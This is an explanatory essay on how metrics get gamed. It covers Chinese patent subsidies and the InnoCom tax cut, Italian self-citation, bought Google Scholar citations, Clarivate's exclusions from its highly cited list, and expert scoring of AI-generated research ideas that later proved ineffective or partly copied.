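InnoCom reduces a successful applicant's income tax rate from 25% to 15% for three years. Companies in eight industries can apply if they spend enough on research and meet some other conditions. Officials score each applicant out of 100, and a company needs 70 points to qualify. Under the 2008 rules, up to 30 of the points depend on the company's recent patents and other intellectual property, such as software copyrights. One invention patent or six lesser rights earn the top grade, and additional ones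 don't raise the score. Bought patents count as much as patents on the company's own inventions.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Losses from Trade*, studied the programme in one large city, where the tax cut was worth an average of about 620,000 yuan a year to each company, or 1.86 million yuan over three years. For a company that met all the other requirements but had no patents, six utility models would be worth about 310,000 yuan each, a far stronger incentive than a refund of filing fees.

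The team compared two groups of eligible companies. The first group had fewer than six lesser rights and no invention patent, which gave it a strong reason to acquire more. The second already had enough for full marks. The number of companies with exactly six rights was not unusual in 2007 but was unusually high in 2008. Companies in the first group also began to acquire new rights faster than those in the second, by about 25% in one estimate. (The paper's text gives this as 0.22%, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.22 means about 25%.) In 2008 they mostly bought patents, and from 2009 they also developed more of their own.

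Wei and colleagues measured patent quality by whether owners paid the annual renewal fee, which averages about 1,000 yuan. After 2008, the renewal rate for patents held by low-count companies fell by 3 to 4.5 percentage points relative to the other group. InnoCom counts only patents granted in the previous three years, so an older patent no longer helps with an application. An owner who lets one lapse rather than pay the fee presumably has little other use for it.

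Other signs of patent quality in the city also worsened. Citations to new patents fell. Before 2008, an additional patent was associated with a 4.1% rise in a company's sales per employee the following year, but afterwards it was associated with a 0.9% fall. These changes are weaker evidence because there was no comparison group and the global financial crisis began at about the same time.

Officials apparently couldn't tell good patents from bad ones. Among companies that won the tax cut in 2008, those whose patents were later cited more or lasted longer had scored no higher. Whether a company had bought or developed its patents also made no difference to its score. Wei and colleagues had no scores for unsuccessful applicants, but it's hard to see why officials would have judged quality more accurately for them.

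Because companies could buy patents, people who couldn't apply for the tax cut also had an incentive to produce cheap ones and sell them to companies that needed a sixth to qualify. After 2008, a growing share of traded patents went from ineligible sellers to eligible companies with few patents. Renewal rates fell for patents bought by eligible companies but not for those bought by ineligible buyers. This is one of the study's most convincing results, since a general decline in Chinese invention should have affected both groups.

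Wei and colleagues acknowledge that companies with plenty of patents are not a true control group for the main comparison, because these companies could respond to the programme by producing more patents to sell. To estimate the total effect, the researchers built an economic model of the city. In the model, the programme causes a net loss of more than 2 billion yuan a year, or 59% of the tax revenue given up. This figure depends much more on the model's assumptions than the cluster at six does.

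### Relabelled research

Companies could also game the minimum research spending requirement. Instead of hiring another engineer, a company just below the threshold might reclassify an office manager's salary as a research cost. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 study of InnoCom by Chen and co-authors, which found that relabelled expenses were a substantial fraction of companies' reported research spending. Chen and co-authors didn't think this made the policy useless, because they concluded that when companies can relabel expenses, a reward for passing a threshold works better than an ordinary research tax credit.

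Relabelling is a purer case of gaming than filing a narrow patent, because the company may change nothing except its accounts. It also complicates studies that use reported research spending to judge whether patent numbers have grown too fast. Dang and Motohashi, for instance, were reassured that the number of patents per yuan of research spending grew more slowly from 2004 to 2008 than in the previous four years. Inflated spending figures could explain some of that slowdown, although nobody has shown that they do.

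### How much of the decline came from subsidies?

Comparing companies can show that a policy changed their behaviour, but not how much of the national trend it explains. Cao and colleagues tried to estimate that share with a model of the whole economy. In their model, companies divide a fixed amount of research time between radical inventions, which greatly improve a product, and incremental ones, which improve it less. A subsidy for each patent pays the same for both, so companies shift towards incremental inventions, which are cheaper. As companies expand their research, they also bid up the pay of skilled researchers, on whom radical inventions depend most. The model resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, with radical invention as the neglected task.

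The 2022 version of the study attributed 42% of the rise in patent quantity and 73% of the fall in quality to the subsidies. In a revision, Cao and colleagues (2023) split quality into two parts and changed the estimates.

| | Change in the data, relative to the trend before 2008 | Change caused by subsidies in the model | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | +35% | +10% | 29% |
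| Share of patents that are radical | −41% | −23% | 56% |
| Quality of incremental patents relative to radical ones | −20% | −15% | 75% |

They counted a patent as radical if a US patent cited it within five years, and measured relative quality by citations.

On these figures, the subsidies caused most of the decline in quality but less than half of the surge in patents. The model also implies that the subsidies damaged invention itself, which is the second harm Campbell described. With subsidies, the rate of invention is 10% higher, but the radical share is 8.0% instead of 10.4%, so companies make about 15% fewer radical inventions.

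The result depends partly on the assumption that research time is fixed. If subsidies had allowed companies to hire more researchers from abroad, for instance, radical inventions might not have fallen. The estimated welfare loss fell from 9.4% in the 2022 paper to 3.3% in the published version, Cao and colleagues (2024), which also estimates a loss of 0.19 percentage points from annual productivity growth. In all three versions, the harm from lower quality outweighs the benefit of more inventions.

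### A study that found higher quality

Lin, Wu and Wu (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Could government lead the way?*. They compared provinces before and after each one introduced subsidies, using data from 1995 to 2010, and found that subsidies raised both the quantity and the technological quality of invention patents. They allowed for permanent differences between provinces and for changes that affected all provinces in the same year, so their comparison is better than Dang and Motohashi's in this respect. They also repeated the analysis as if each province had started its subsidies one, two or three years early. These hypothetical subsidies had no significant effect, which suggests that patents weren't already rising faster in the provinces about to adopt the policy.

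Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured quality. They measured technological quality by the total number of citations, claims and named inventors across a province's patents. All three totals can rise even when the average patent gets worse. If a province goes from 1,000 patents with an average of 2 citations to 1,500 with an average of 1.6, total citations rise from 2,000 to 2,400 while the average falls by a fifth. Citations would show an improvement in average quality only if they rose by a larger percentage than the number of patents.

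Lin and colleagues also measured the share of applications that applicants withdrew and the share of granted patents that stayed in force for at least five years. Subsidies had no significant effect on either share. The study is therefore good evidence that subsidies produced more patents with some technical content, but weak evidence that they improved the typical patent. It also gives no sign that the typical invention patent got worse.

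The two studies also measured claims differently. Lin and colleagues counted the claims in each patent, while Dang and Motohashi measured the length of the main claim. A patent with ten long, narrow claims would score well in the first study and poorly in the second.

The effects may also depend on the type of patent. In *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications*, Long and Wang (2014) found that policies to promote patents lowered average quality, as measured by withdrawals and renewals. Lin and colleagues report that, in the version published in 2016, the negative relationship held for utility models and designs but not for invention patents. Chen and Zhang (2018) found that subsidies increased only design patents. If these findings are right, the full examination that invention patents undergo may have protected them from the worst effects.

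The studies also cover different periods and incentives. Lin and colleagues' data end in 2010, so they mostly cover the years when fee subsidies were modest. Beijing, for example, refunded up to 950 yuan for filing and 1,200 yuan for examination. Wei and colleagues examined a tax cut worth hundreds of times as much, and they date the fall in quality from 2008, as do Cao and colleagues. The findings are compatible if the weak incentive did little harm before 2008 and the stronger one did more afterwards.

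There are also statistical reasons for caution about the favourable result. Lin and colleagues assumed that a subsidy takes several years to have its full effect, with the remaining gap shrinking by 40% a year. When they assumed the gap shrank by 60% a year or more, the effects on quantity and quality were no longer significant. They give reasons for preferring the slower adjustment, but a result that depends on this choice isn't very secure. Nearly every province also had subsidies by the end of 2007, so the last three years of data include almost no unsubsidised provinces for comparison.

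They also found that long-run gains in technological quality depended on growth in the number of experienced applicants, not newcomers. Provinces that gave priority to selected companies saw gains on every measure. This suggests that subsidies can help established inventors file good ideas but tempt newcomers to file bad ones. However, governments chose these companies because they were already strong, so the companies might have improved anyway.

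Using a survey of Chinese employers, *Do Innovation Subsidies Make Chinese Firms More Innovative?* reports that subsidised companies received more patents and were more likely to launch new products, but didn't necessarily receive more patents abroad. The new products suggest that the subsidised companies did some real work. However, the subsidies went preferentially to state-owned and politically connected companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the money.

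### Ending the subsidies

China's patent office has moved away from rewarding quantity. According to China IP Law Update, a January 2021 notice required local governments to stop subsidising filings and examinations by the end of that June, and to end rewards for granted patents by 2025. China Daily's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reported that the remaining aid was to fall by at least 25 percentage points a year. The government also replaced its target for invention patents per 10,000 people with one for "high-value" invention patents. According to National Law Review, the patent office said in January 2026 that it was still working to eliminate local subsidies completely.

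The notice covers payments for filing and obtaining patents. InnoCom rewards companies for owning patents, so ending the payments would not by itself remove the incentive to own them.

China's patent grants fell by 16% in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026). Grants of utility models fell by 27% and invention patents by 7%, while designs rose by nearly 4%. Halfway through the year, the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner had reported a 29% drop in invention patents, so those grants must have recovered in the second half.

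The fall has several possible causes, so it isn't simply the earlier experiment in reverse. The patent office had also introduced an examination system for utility models and was cracking down on what it calls irregular applications, such as batches with obviously similar content. National Law Review reported that the office investigated 597,000 irregular applications in 2024, down from 815,000 in 2021, and they still made up about 10% of filings in 2025. The crackdown is due to intensify in 2026, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Work Report of the 2026 Directors' Conference* (2026).

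The policy also applied to the whole country at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Grants are a slow indicator, because an invention patent granted in 2025 may come from an application filed years earlier. If Chen and Zhang are right that subsidies had mainly increased design patents, ending the subsidies should have reduced those first, yet they were the only kind that increased. A better test would compare provinces that cut their subsidies early with those that waited, and would check renewals as well as the number of patents.

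### Italy's citation thresholds

A 2010 university reform in Italy provides a similar test for citations. It created a national agency to evaluate research and required academics to obtain a national qualification before they could apply for a post as an associate or full professor. In the sciences and engineering, candidates had to pass thresholds on two of three measures: the number of journal articles, the number of citations, and the *h-index*, which is the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. The thresholds were initially medians, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on two measures. A committee then made the final decision.

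The rules counted citations that researchers gave to their own work. Citing oneself can raise both the citation count and the h-index, and those two were enough to pass. Researchers could also form citation clubs, whose members agree to cite each other. (Some researchers buy citations outright, which the next section covers.)

Clubs are hard to detect because a citation to a colleague usually has a legitimate reason. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, therefore looked for signs of gaming in national totals. They defined a country's *inwardness* as

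I = 100 × S / C,

where C is the number of citations that the country's papers receive and S is the number of those that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 250 come from papers with an Italian author, Italy's inwardness is 25%.

High inwardness can have an innocent cause. The United States has the highest level in the study because it publishes so much, which gives its researchers more American papers to cite. The team therefore looked for a sudden change that other countries didn't share, using the G10, a group of eleven rich countries, for comparison.

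| Increase in inwardness, in percentage points | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Italy's increase was 6.5 points larger in the second period than in the first, while the other countries' average increase was 2.4 points larger. The difference of about 4 points is a rough estimate of the reform's effect. Comparing Italy with Germany alone reduces the estimate to 2.7 points. Italy rose from sixth place to second, behind the United States, and had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields.

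International collaboration does not appear to explain Italy's rise in inwardness. More collaboration does raise the measure, because if an Italian and a French researcher write a paper together, a later citation from a purely French paper counts as a home citation for Italy too. But Italy had no unusual increase in collaboration, and by the end of the period it had the lowest collaboration rate of the European countries in the study.

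Another possibility is that Italian researchers moved into narrower specialities where they had fewer foreign papers to cite. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this but consider it implausible, because researchers in most fields would have had to do it at the same time, and only in Italy.

The timing is less clear, because Italy's inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, slightly before the new rules took effect. The team attributes this to the measure recording citations under the year of the cited paper. A researcher who wanted more citations in 2012 could cite a paper from 2009, which would raise inwardness for 2009. This explanation is reasonable, but it also makes the date of the change harder to use as evidence.

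### Fifty countries

Four years later, Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, found a flaw in the first study. It had counted all citations up to 2016, which covered 17 years for papers from 2000 but only one year for papers from 2016. Citations from a paper's own authors tend to come early, so home citations looked more common among recent papers. When Baccini and Petrovich counted only citations from the year of publication and the year after, the share of home citations fell over time in most of the 50 countries they examined.

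Italy still diverged from the other G10 countries from about 2010, so the flaw doesn't explain its unusual trend. But with the shorter window, only citations made in 2010 and 2011 count for a paper published in 2010, and the ministry didn't issue its rules for the first thresholds until June 2012. If the divergence began with papers published in 2010, some researchers must have acted in anticipation of the rules, or something else contributed.

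Besides the broad measure of home citation used for inwardness, the new study used a narrow one that counts only authors citing their own earlier papers. Italy's trend was unusual on both measures, and the gap between them stayed stable. Citation clubs among researchers who never write together would have raised only the broad measure, so ordinary self-citation seems a more likely explanation than clubs for most of Italy's excess.

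In China, the share of broad home citations rose by 24 percentage points between 1996 and 2018, while the share of narrow ones fell by 22. By 2018, Chinese researchers had many more Chinese papers to cite, and Baccini and Petrovich also see signs that other countries increasingly cite China's international work. Inwardness can therefore rise a great deal without more self-citation.

Besides Italy, eleven countries had unusual trends on both measures: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. All had introduced policies that directly or indirectly rewarded publications or citations. In Malaysia, the rise in home citations followed a 2007 government plan that judged publication quality by the share of staff with at least 100 citations. Indonesia introduced a national index in 2017 that combined papers, citations and the h-index,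 and some top scorers had inflated their results by citing themselves excessively or forming networks.

This is weaker evidence than the Italian comparison, because Baccini and Petrovich identified the unusual countries first and then looked into their policies. Many of the other 38 countries probably introduced rewards for publishing in recent years too. Baccini and Petrovich say they cannot offer a full causal explanation or show that all of the extra self-citation was opportunistic.

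Belgium, Croatia and Sweden also use citations to evaluate universities but have no unusual self-citation. The researchers think this is because citations there affect a university's budget through a complicated formula, whereas in Italy an individual must meet citation thresholds to become a professor. Five extra self-citations might qualify an Italian researcher for promotion but would gain a Swedish one almost nothing.

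Research on individual Italian scientists supports this explanation. Baccini and colleagues cite a study of four research areas by Seeber and co-authors, in which scientists who still needed the qualification significantly increased their self-citations after 2010. Another study, by Scarpa and co-authors, found an unusual peak in self-citation among Italian engineers in 2013, the year of the qualification's second round. These studies and the national figures show that a citation to an Italian paper became a less reliable sign that someone else had found it useful, but they don't show whether Italian research became better or worse.

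## Citation records and undercover purchases of citations

Universities in many countries consult the same citation measures that Italy wrote into its thresholds. A paper's *citation count* is the number of later works that list it among their references, and a researcher's count is the total for all their papers. A journal's *impact factor* for 2026 is the number of citations made that year to its articles from 2024 and 2025, divided by the number of those articles. A journal that published 100 articles in those two years and received 200 citations to them in 2026 has an impact factor of 2.0, and another 50 citations would raise it to 2.5.

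A few citations can raise a researcher's h-index. Suppose a researcher has seven papers with 20, 12, 9, 6, 5, 5 and 3 citations. Six papers have at least five citations each, but only four have at least six, so the h-index is 5. One more citation for each of the two papers with five raises it to 6, and the researcher can supply both in the reference list of a single new paper. This increases the total citation count by 3% and the h-index by 20%. Two more citations to the top paper would have left the h-index unchanged. Going from 6 to 7 takes seven further citations, including four to the least-cited paper, which must come from four separate works. In general, an h-index of n needs at least n² citations.

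### What long-term trends can show

In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018), Fire and Guestrin looked for evidence of Goodhart's law in a database of more than 120 million papers. The number of papers published each year rose from about 174,000 in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014. Papers got shorter, while author and reference lists got longer, and self-citations increased. Researchers who started in the 1950s had a few co-authors over 25 years, while those who started in the 1990s averaged more than 60 over a similar period. Fire and Guestrin conclude that paper counts, citation counts and the h-index have become targets and are losing their value.

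Newer figures show that the growth has continued. Zhang (2026) states in a news report that the 2026 edition of the *Journal Citation Reports* covers 22,643 journals, 521 of which received an impact factor for the first time. China and India had the fastest growth in authors from 2023 to 2025, at 23% and 12%.

Gaming would produce trends like these, but so would several harmless changes. Large experiments need more people. Reference lists grow when there is more to cite, and if every paper lists 40 references instead of 20, the average citation count doubles without anyone trying to raise it. Larger teams also produce more self-citations automatically, because a reference counts as a self-citation if the two papers share any author. The share of self-citations can fall while their number rises, for example from 2 in 20 references to 3 in 40.

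Changes in databases can also affect trends. Fire and Guestrin based much of their analysis on 22 million papers that had at least five references and a DOI, a digital identifier that publishers began assigning around 2000. Older papers have one only if a publisher registered them later, so the sample from the early decades may be unusual. A trend is better evidence of gaming when it shifts as the rewards shift, as Italian self-citation did, but the most direct evidence comes from observing the gaming itself.

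### Fifty citations for an invented author

Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for academic work, shows researchers' citation counts and h-indexes on their profiles. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, asked more than 30,000 people at ten top universities how they evaluate candidates for jobs and promotion. Most of the 574 who replied said they considered citations, and over 60% of those who did used Google Scholar as their main source. The response rate was under 2%, so we can't infer from the survey how common this is among academics generally, but it shows that some influential evaluators rely on the site.

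The team then collected about 1.6 million profiles by following links between co-authors, starting from two of its own members. It found 1,016 established researchers whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in one year, with the jump making up at least a quarter of their total. From the irregular profiles, it picked five highly suspicious authors and compared each with a similar researcher. On average, 96% of the suspicious authors' citations in their peak year were missing from Scopus, a database that covers only selected journals. The figure for the comparison group was 43%.

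The papers that cited the suspicious authors often had absurd references. In 18 of the 50 that the team examined, the main text never mentioned any of the author's works listed in the bibliography. Elsewhere, the team found a three-page paper with more than 200 references, 167 of them to one person. Another scientist received 2,025 citations in a single year, exactly 45 from each of 45 papers. If those papers all cited the same 45 works, each work gained 45 citations, the minimum needed for an h-index of 45.

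Ibrahim and colleagues next tested how hard this would be. They invented a researcher at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news that each cited only the other 19, and uploaded them to three sites that host papers without peer review. Google Scholar credited the researcher with 380 citations, 19 for each article, and an h-index of 19. It ranked the researcher as the 36th most-cited person in the field of fake news. One of the sites deleted the articles after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

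The team also found a website selling an "H-index & Citations Booster" service, contacted it in the researcher's name, and bought 50 citations. The citations appeared in five papers, four of them published consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Other people seemed to have bought citations too. One author received the same 23 citations from three of the five papers, and another the same 18 from all five.

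This single purchase proves that citations are for sale. Some researchers had received emails offering them a fee to cite particular articles, but those offers could have been scams. In this case, the seller delivered the citations, placing them in a journal as well as on sites that anyone can upload to. The purchase doesn't show how many researchers buy citations, whether the other beneficiaries paid for theirs, or whether anyone has got a job this way.

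The search of profiles can't be used to work out the missing rate either. The 1,016 researchers are about 0.06% of those collected, but some may have become famous honestly, and the filter would miss careful buyers. For example, a researcher who already receives 200 citations a year could buy 50 more every year and stay far below a tenfold jump.

### Google's response

In May 2025 the scientist Reese Richardson checked whether anything had changed. *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) describes a WhatsApp advertisement offering 100 citations for $300. At that price, the two citations that raised the h-index from 5 to 6 in the example above would cost $6. The seller pointed to the profile of an apparent client whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Because the increase was only ninefold, Ibrahim and colleagues' filter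 would not have flagged it.

Many of the client's citations came from two fake journals, one of which had an article about ChatGPT dated 2015. Richardson downloaded the journals' 385 articles and found about 3,000 references that appeared in more than one article. From this he estimated that the operation had served dozens of clients, if not hundreds, though he stresses that the analysis was rough.

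Within a week of the news coverage, Google had removed the citations of Larry, a cat that Richardson had helped make famous as a highly cited author. It had not removed the purchased citations from other fake papers that he had helped expose a year earlier. PhilPapers, a philosophy index through which the two journals had reached Google Scholar, deleted all their articles within days of his post. Google could presumably have done the same, so lack of effort seems to explain its failure to remove the citations better than technical difficulty does.

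### Cartels and paper mills

Journals as well as researchers can form citation clubs, also known as *citation cartels*. Paper mills, companies that write fake papers and sell places on the author list, also trade citations, but on an industrial scale. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes 416 papers retracted in 2022, over 90% of them from three Chinese mills. More than 40% of these papers cited one another. According to *Fake publications in biomedical science*, mills also bribe editors, sometimes by promising to cite the editor's journal in their other fake papers. Such a promise can be valuable because a few dozen citations are enough to noticeably improve a small journal's impact factor.

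Nobody knows how large the paper-mill industry is. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* puts the number of suspected paper-mill papers over the past 20 years at more than 400,000. *Beyond genuine collaboration* gives a range of 3% to 15% for the suspected share of biomedical papers, depending on the field and how strict the test is.

### Clarivate's exclusions

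Clarivate, which owns the citation database Web of Science, publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers. It starts with researchers whose papers are in the top 1% by citations for their field and year, then removes those whose records look suspicious. The list matters to universities because it feeds into the Academic Ranking of World Universities. Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list* gives grounds for removal including excessive self-citation, citation rings, implausible numbers of papers and retractions for misconduct. The figures below come from that page and from Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025).

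| List | Researchers excluded |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 (4.5% of candidates) |
| 2022 | about 500 |
| 2023 | about 1,000 |
| 2024 | 2,045 (23% of candidates) |
| 2025 | about 2,400 |
| 2026 | not given |

Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), which accompanied the list of 18 November 2026, gives the number of people named (6,802) but not the number excluded.

Clarivate was also looking harder between 2021 and 2025, so the eightfold rise in exclusions doesn't mean that gaming grew eightfold. In 2022 it began checking candidates against a database of retractions, and in 2025 it applied all of its criteria to everyone, having previously applied some of them by hand to particular regions or fields. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *why are more researchers now screened out citations leaders list* points out that exclusion is not a finding of misconduct. Times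 Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* reports that Clarivate withheld 432 potential awards in 2025 for extreme numbers of papers, mostly from researchers in China. Clarivate says that in China and some other Asian countries, senior scientists often become authors because of their rank, which may be a poor custom but isn't necessarily an attempt to game the list.

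Even so, Clarivate named 6,868 people in 2025, so the 2,400 it excluded made up about a quarter of the candidates. Clarivate's *Evaluation and selection* (2025) describes the people on the list as one in 1,000 of the world's researchers, which would make the excluded group fewer than one in 2,500. A practice can therefore be very rare among researchers in general but common among the most cited, as in the novelty prize where one paper in a thousand contained an exploit and those papers took every award.

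Mathematics was hit hardest because mathematicians cite few papers and work in many small specialities, so a modest group of colleagues citing one another can outscore the most influential people in the field. Clarivate dropped the category in 2023 after a single topic came to dominate it, with signs of gaming. It restored the category in 2025 but did not count suspect papers or papers by people it had rejected the year before. The Spanish mathematician Domingo Docampo assessed Clarivate's nominees with his own algorithm, which weights citations by the quality of the citing work. Clarivate said the two methods agreed.

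### How each side adapts

Clarivate keeps its exact thresholds secret and adjusts them every year, arguing that publishing them would encourage gaming. If it announced a limit of, say, 30% self-citation, people could stop at 29%. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking its decisions. Clarivate does not review individual cases on request, so a researcher it excluded by mistake may never learn why.

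Each check also makes another way of inflating citation counts more attractive. Discounting self-citations gives people a reason to trade citations with colleagues. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) offers a free tool whose score also ignores citations from a researcher's co-authors and institution. But a purchased citation usually comes from a stranger's paper, so such a score would probably count it as independent recognition. Alam says the scores should not be used for hiring or funding.

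Ibrahim and colleagues propose a check for bulk purchases of citations. Their *c²-index* is the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. Most scientists score very low because few papers cite the same person repeatedly. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45, but some Nobel laureates also exceed 40, since other scientists often cite several of their papers together. The team therefore multiplies the index by the share of a researcher's citations that are concentrated in this way. No Nobel laureate had an adjusted score above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5.

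The index would not have caught the team's own purchase, because the 50 citations came from five papers and on their own can't produce a c²-index above 5. If databases published the index, larger sellers could adapt by spreading citations across more papers. Using 405 papers with 5 citations each, instead of 45 papers with 45 each, would keep the total at 2,025 but cut the index from 45 to 5. Producing nine times as many papers would once have been expensive, but language models have made fake papers very cheap.

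Impact factors have changed in similar ways. In Zhang's interview (2026), Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, mentions eight journals that Clarivate suppressed that year for abnormal citations. Clarivate now also ignores citations to and from retracted papers when it calculates impact factors, though these are only 0.04% of its database. Journals that can't earn a good impact factor may advertise a different metric instead. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 5 December carried a headline about 20,000 journals with dubious "impact factors".

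### In defence of counting citations

Much of the behaviour these filters detect is normal. A chemist who develops a method and uses it in ten later papers should cite the original each time, because readers need to know where the method came from. Close colleagues cite one another because they work on the same problems. Alam calls such citations "not illegitimate", and argues only that a single total doesn't show how many there are. *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (Ioannidis, 2026) gives figures for top-cited scientists both with and without self-citations, so readers can see how much difference self-citations make.

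Retractions among those scientists are also fairly rare. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) found that 3.3% of 217,097 scientists with top career-long citation records had at least one retracted paper. Those who did had higher self-citation rates. The low retraction rate is only mildly reassuring, since people can inflate their citations for years without having to retract anything.

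Citation counts seem to carry real information. Fire and Guestrin, who criticize the h-index, cite research showing that it can predict academic achievement, though such studies often measure achievement partly by papers and citations. The Nobel prizes provide a more independent check. Clarivate uses very high citation counts to help identify likely winners, and named 22 people in 2026, according to Research Information's *Clarivate names 22 Citation Laureates for 2026* (2026). Dozens of the people it named in earlier years have gone on to win.

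Totals for large groups are also harder to distort than individual records. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each receive 50 citations a year. Someone who buys 50 more doubles their own count but raises the field's total by only 0.1%. A funder comparing whole fields could ignore the purchase, but a committee choosing between two candidates could be badly misled. Even a large group's total can be distorted when many people respond to the same incentive, because their small distortions add up instead of cancelling out.

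## Expert checks of research ideas that scored as novel

Citations take years to arrive, so anyone choosing which research to start has to judge the idea itself. Developers of "AI scientists", systems that propose research ideas and sometimes also run the experiments, usually have an LLM judge or a few experts score the ideas for novelty. A high score can mislead in three ways. The rater may not know the earlier work that an idea repeats. The idea may be new but worthless. Or someone may have optimised the idea generator to produce whatever the rater likes. A better literature search would catch a repeated idea, but not a new idea that fails when someone tries it.

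### AI proposals and human proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of the same topics, of which only about 200 were distinct. The program expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament judged by the same model. An AI model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in one style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing who had written them.

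The experts gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. When one of the researchers picked the best AI proposals instead of leaving the choice to the model, their average novelty score was 5.81. The difference in novelty was statistically significant in three kinds of test. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

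The human proposals weren't the researchers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The experts also often disagreed. When the team used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the proposals, the other half agreed with them only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so the experts seem to have rewarded interesting ideas with little regard for feasibility.

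### Carrying out the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one proposal each, chosen at random within their preferred topics. The AI had written 24 of these and people had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and each wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

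| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on all four, but those differences were not significant when the team counted each idea once. The AI ideas therefore no longer scored higher, but the study leaves open whether they were worse. Regressional Goodhart doesn't explain the fall, because the team didn't use the experts' scores to choose which ideas to carry out.

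The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons with existing methods. Six of the AI proposals called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automated ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. People spent less time carrying out AI ideas than human ones (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the code just as highly and found the papers about as faithful to the original proposals.

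This is mainly evidence of ideas that were new but not worth much. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored about as high on novelty as the human ones, but their effectiveness score of 4 lies between "mostly ineffective" and "mixed results" on the reviewers' scale. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since a failed experiment can't make an idea less new. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have led them to score everything else lower.

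In this sample, the experts' first scores gave a funder little reason to expect the top-ranked proposals to turn out best, which is the most worrying result for anyone who has to pick ideas in advance. The correlation between an idea's novelty scores before and after was −0.02 for the AI ideas and −0.08 for the human ones. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. The samples are small, and with 24 ideas the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4. Disagreement between reviewers would also hide part of any real relationship.

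### Searching for copied sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts a different job. They told the experts to assume that a set of AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to find the sources. The set had 50 documents. The researchers generated 36 of them with Si and colleagues' program and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system released in 2024. The experts used this scale:

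| Score | Overlap with earlier work | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 18% |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier works without credit | 18% |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match | 32% |
| 2 | Slight resemblance | 28% |
| 1 | Completely original | 4% |

Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the supposed sources' authors about every document that had scored 4 or 5. Some authors didn't reply. Counting only confirmed cases, 14% of the documents scored 5 and 10% scored 4. These included two of the four published examples that Si and colleagues had chosen.

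One of those two examples shows how the original reviewers could have missed the overlap. It proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers, and each step matched a step in a 2023 paper. But the proposal used new names for the parts, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. Si and colleagues' reviewers scored a mixture of human and AI proposals on several qualities, and spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. They did consider earlier work, since 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers. But they did not know the 2023 paper, a search for "resonance graph" would probably not have led them to it, and they had no reason to suspect that the proposal disguised existing work.

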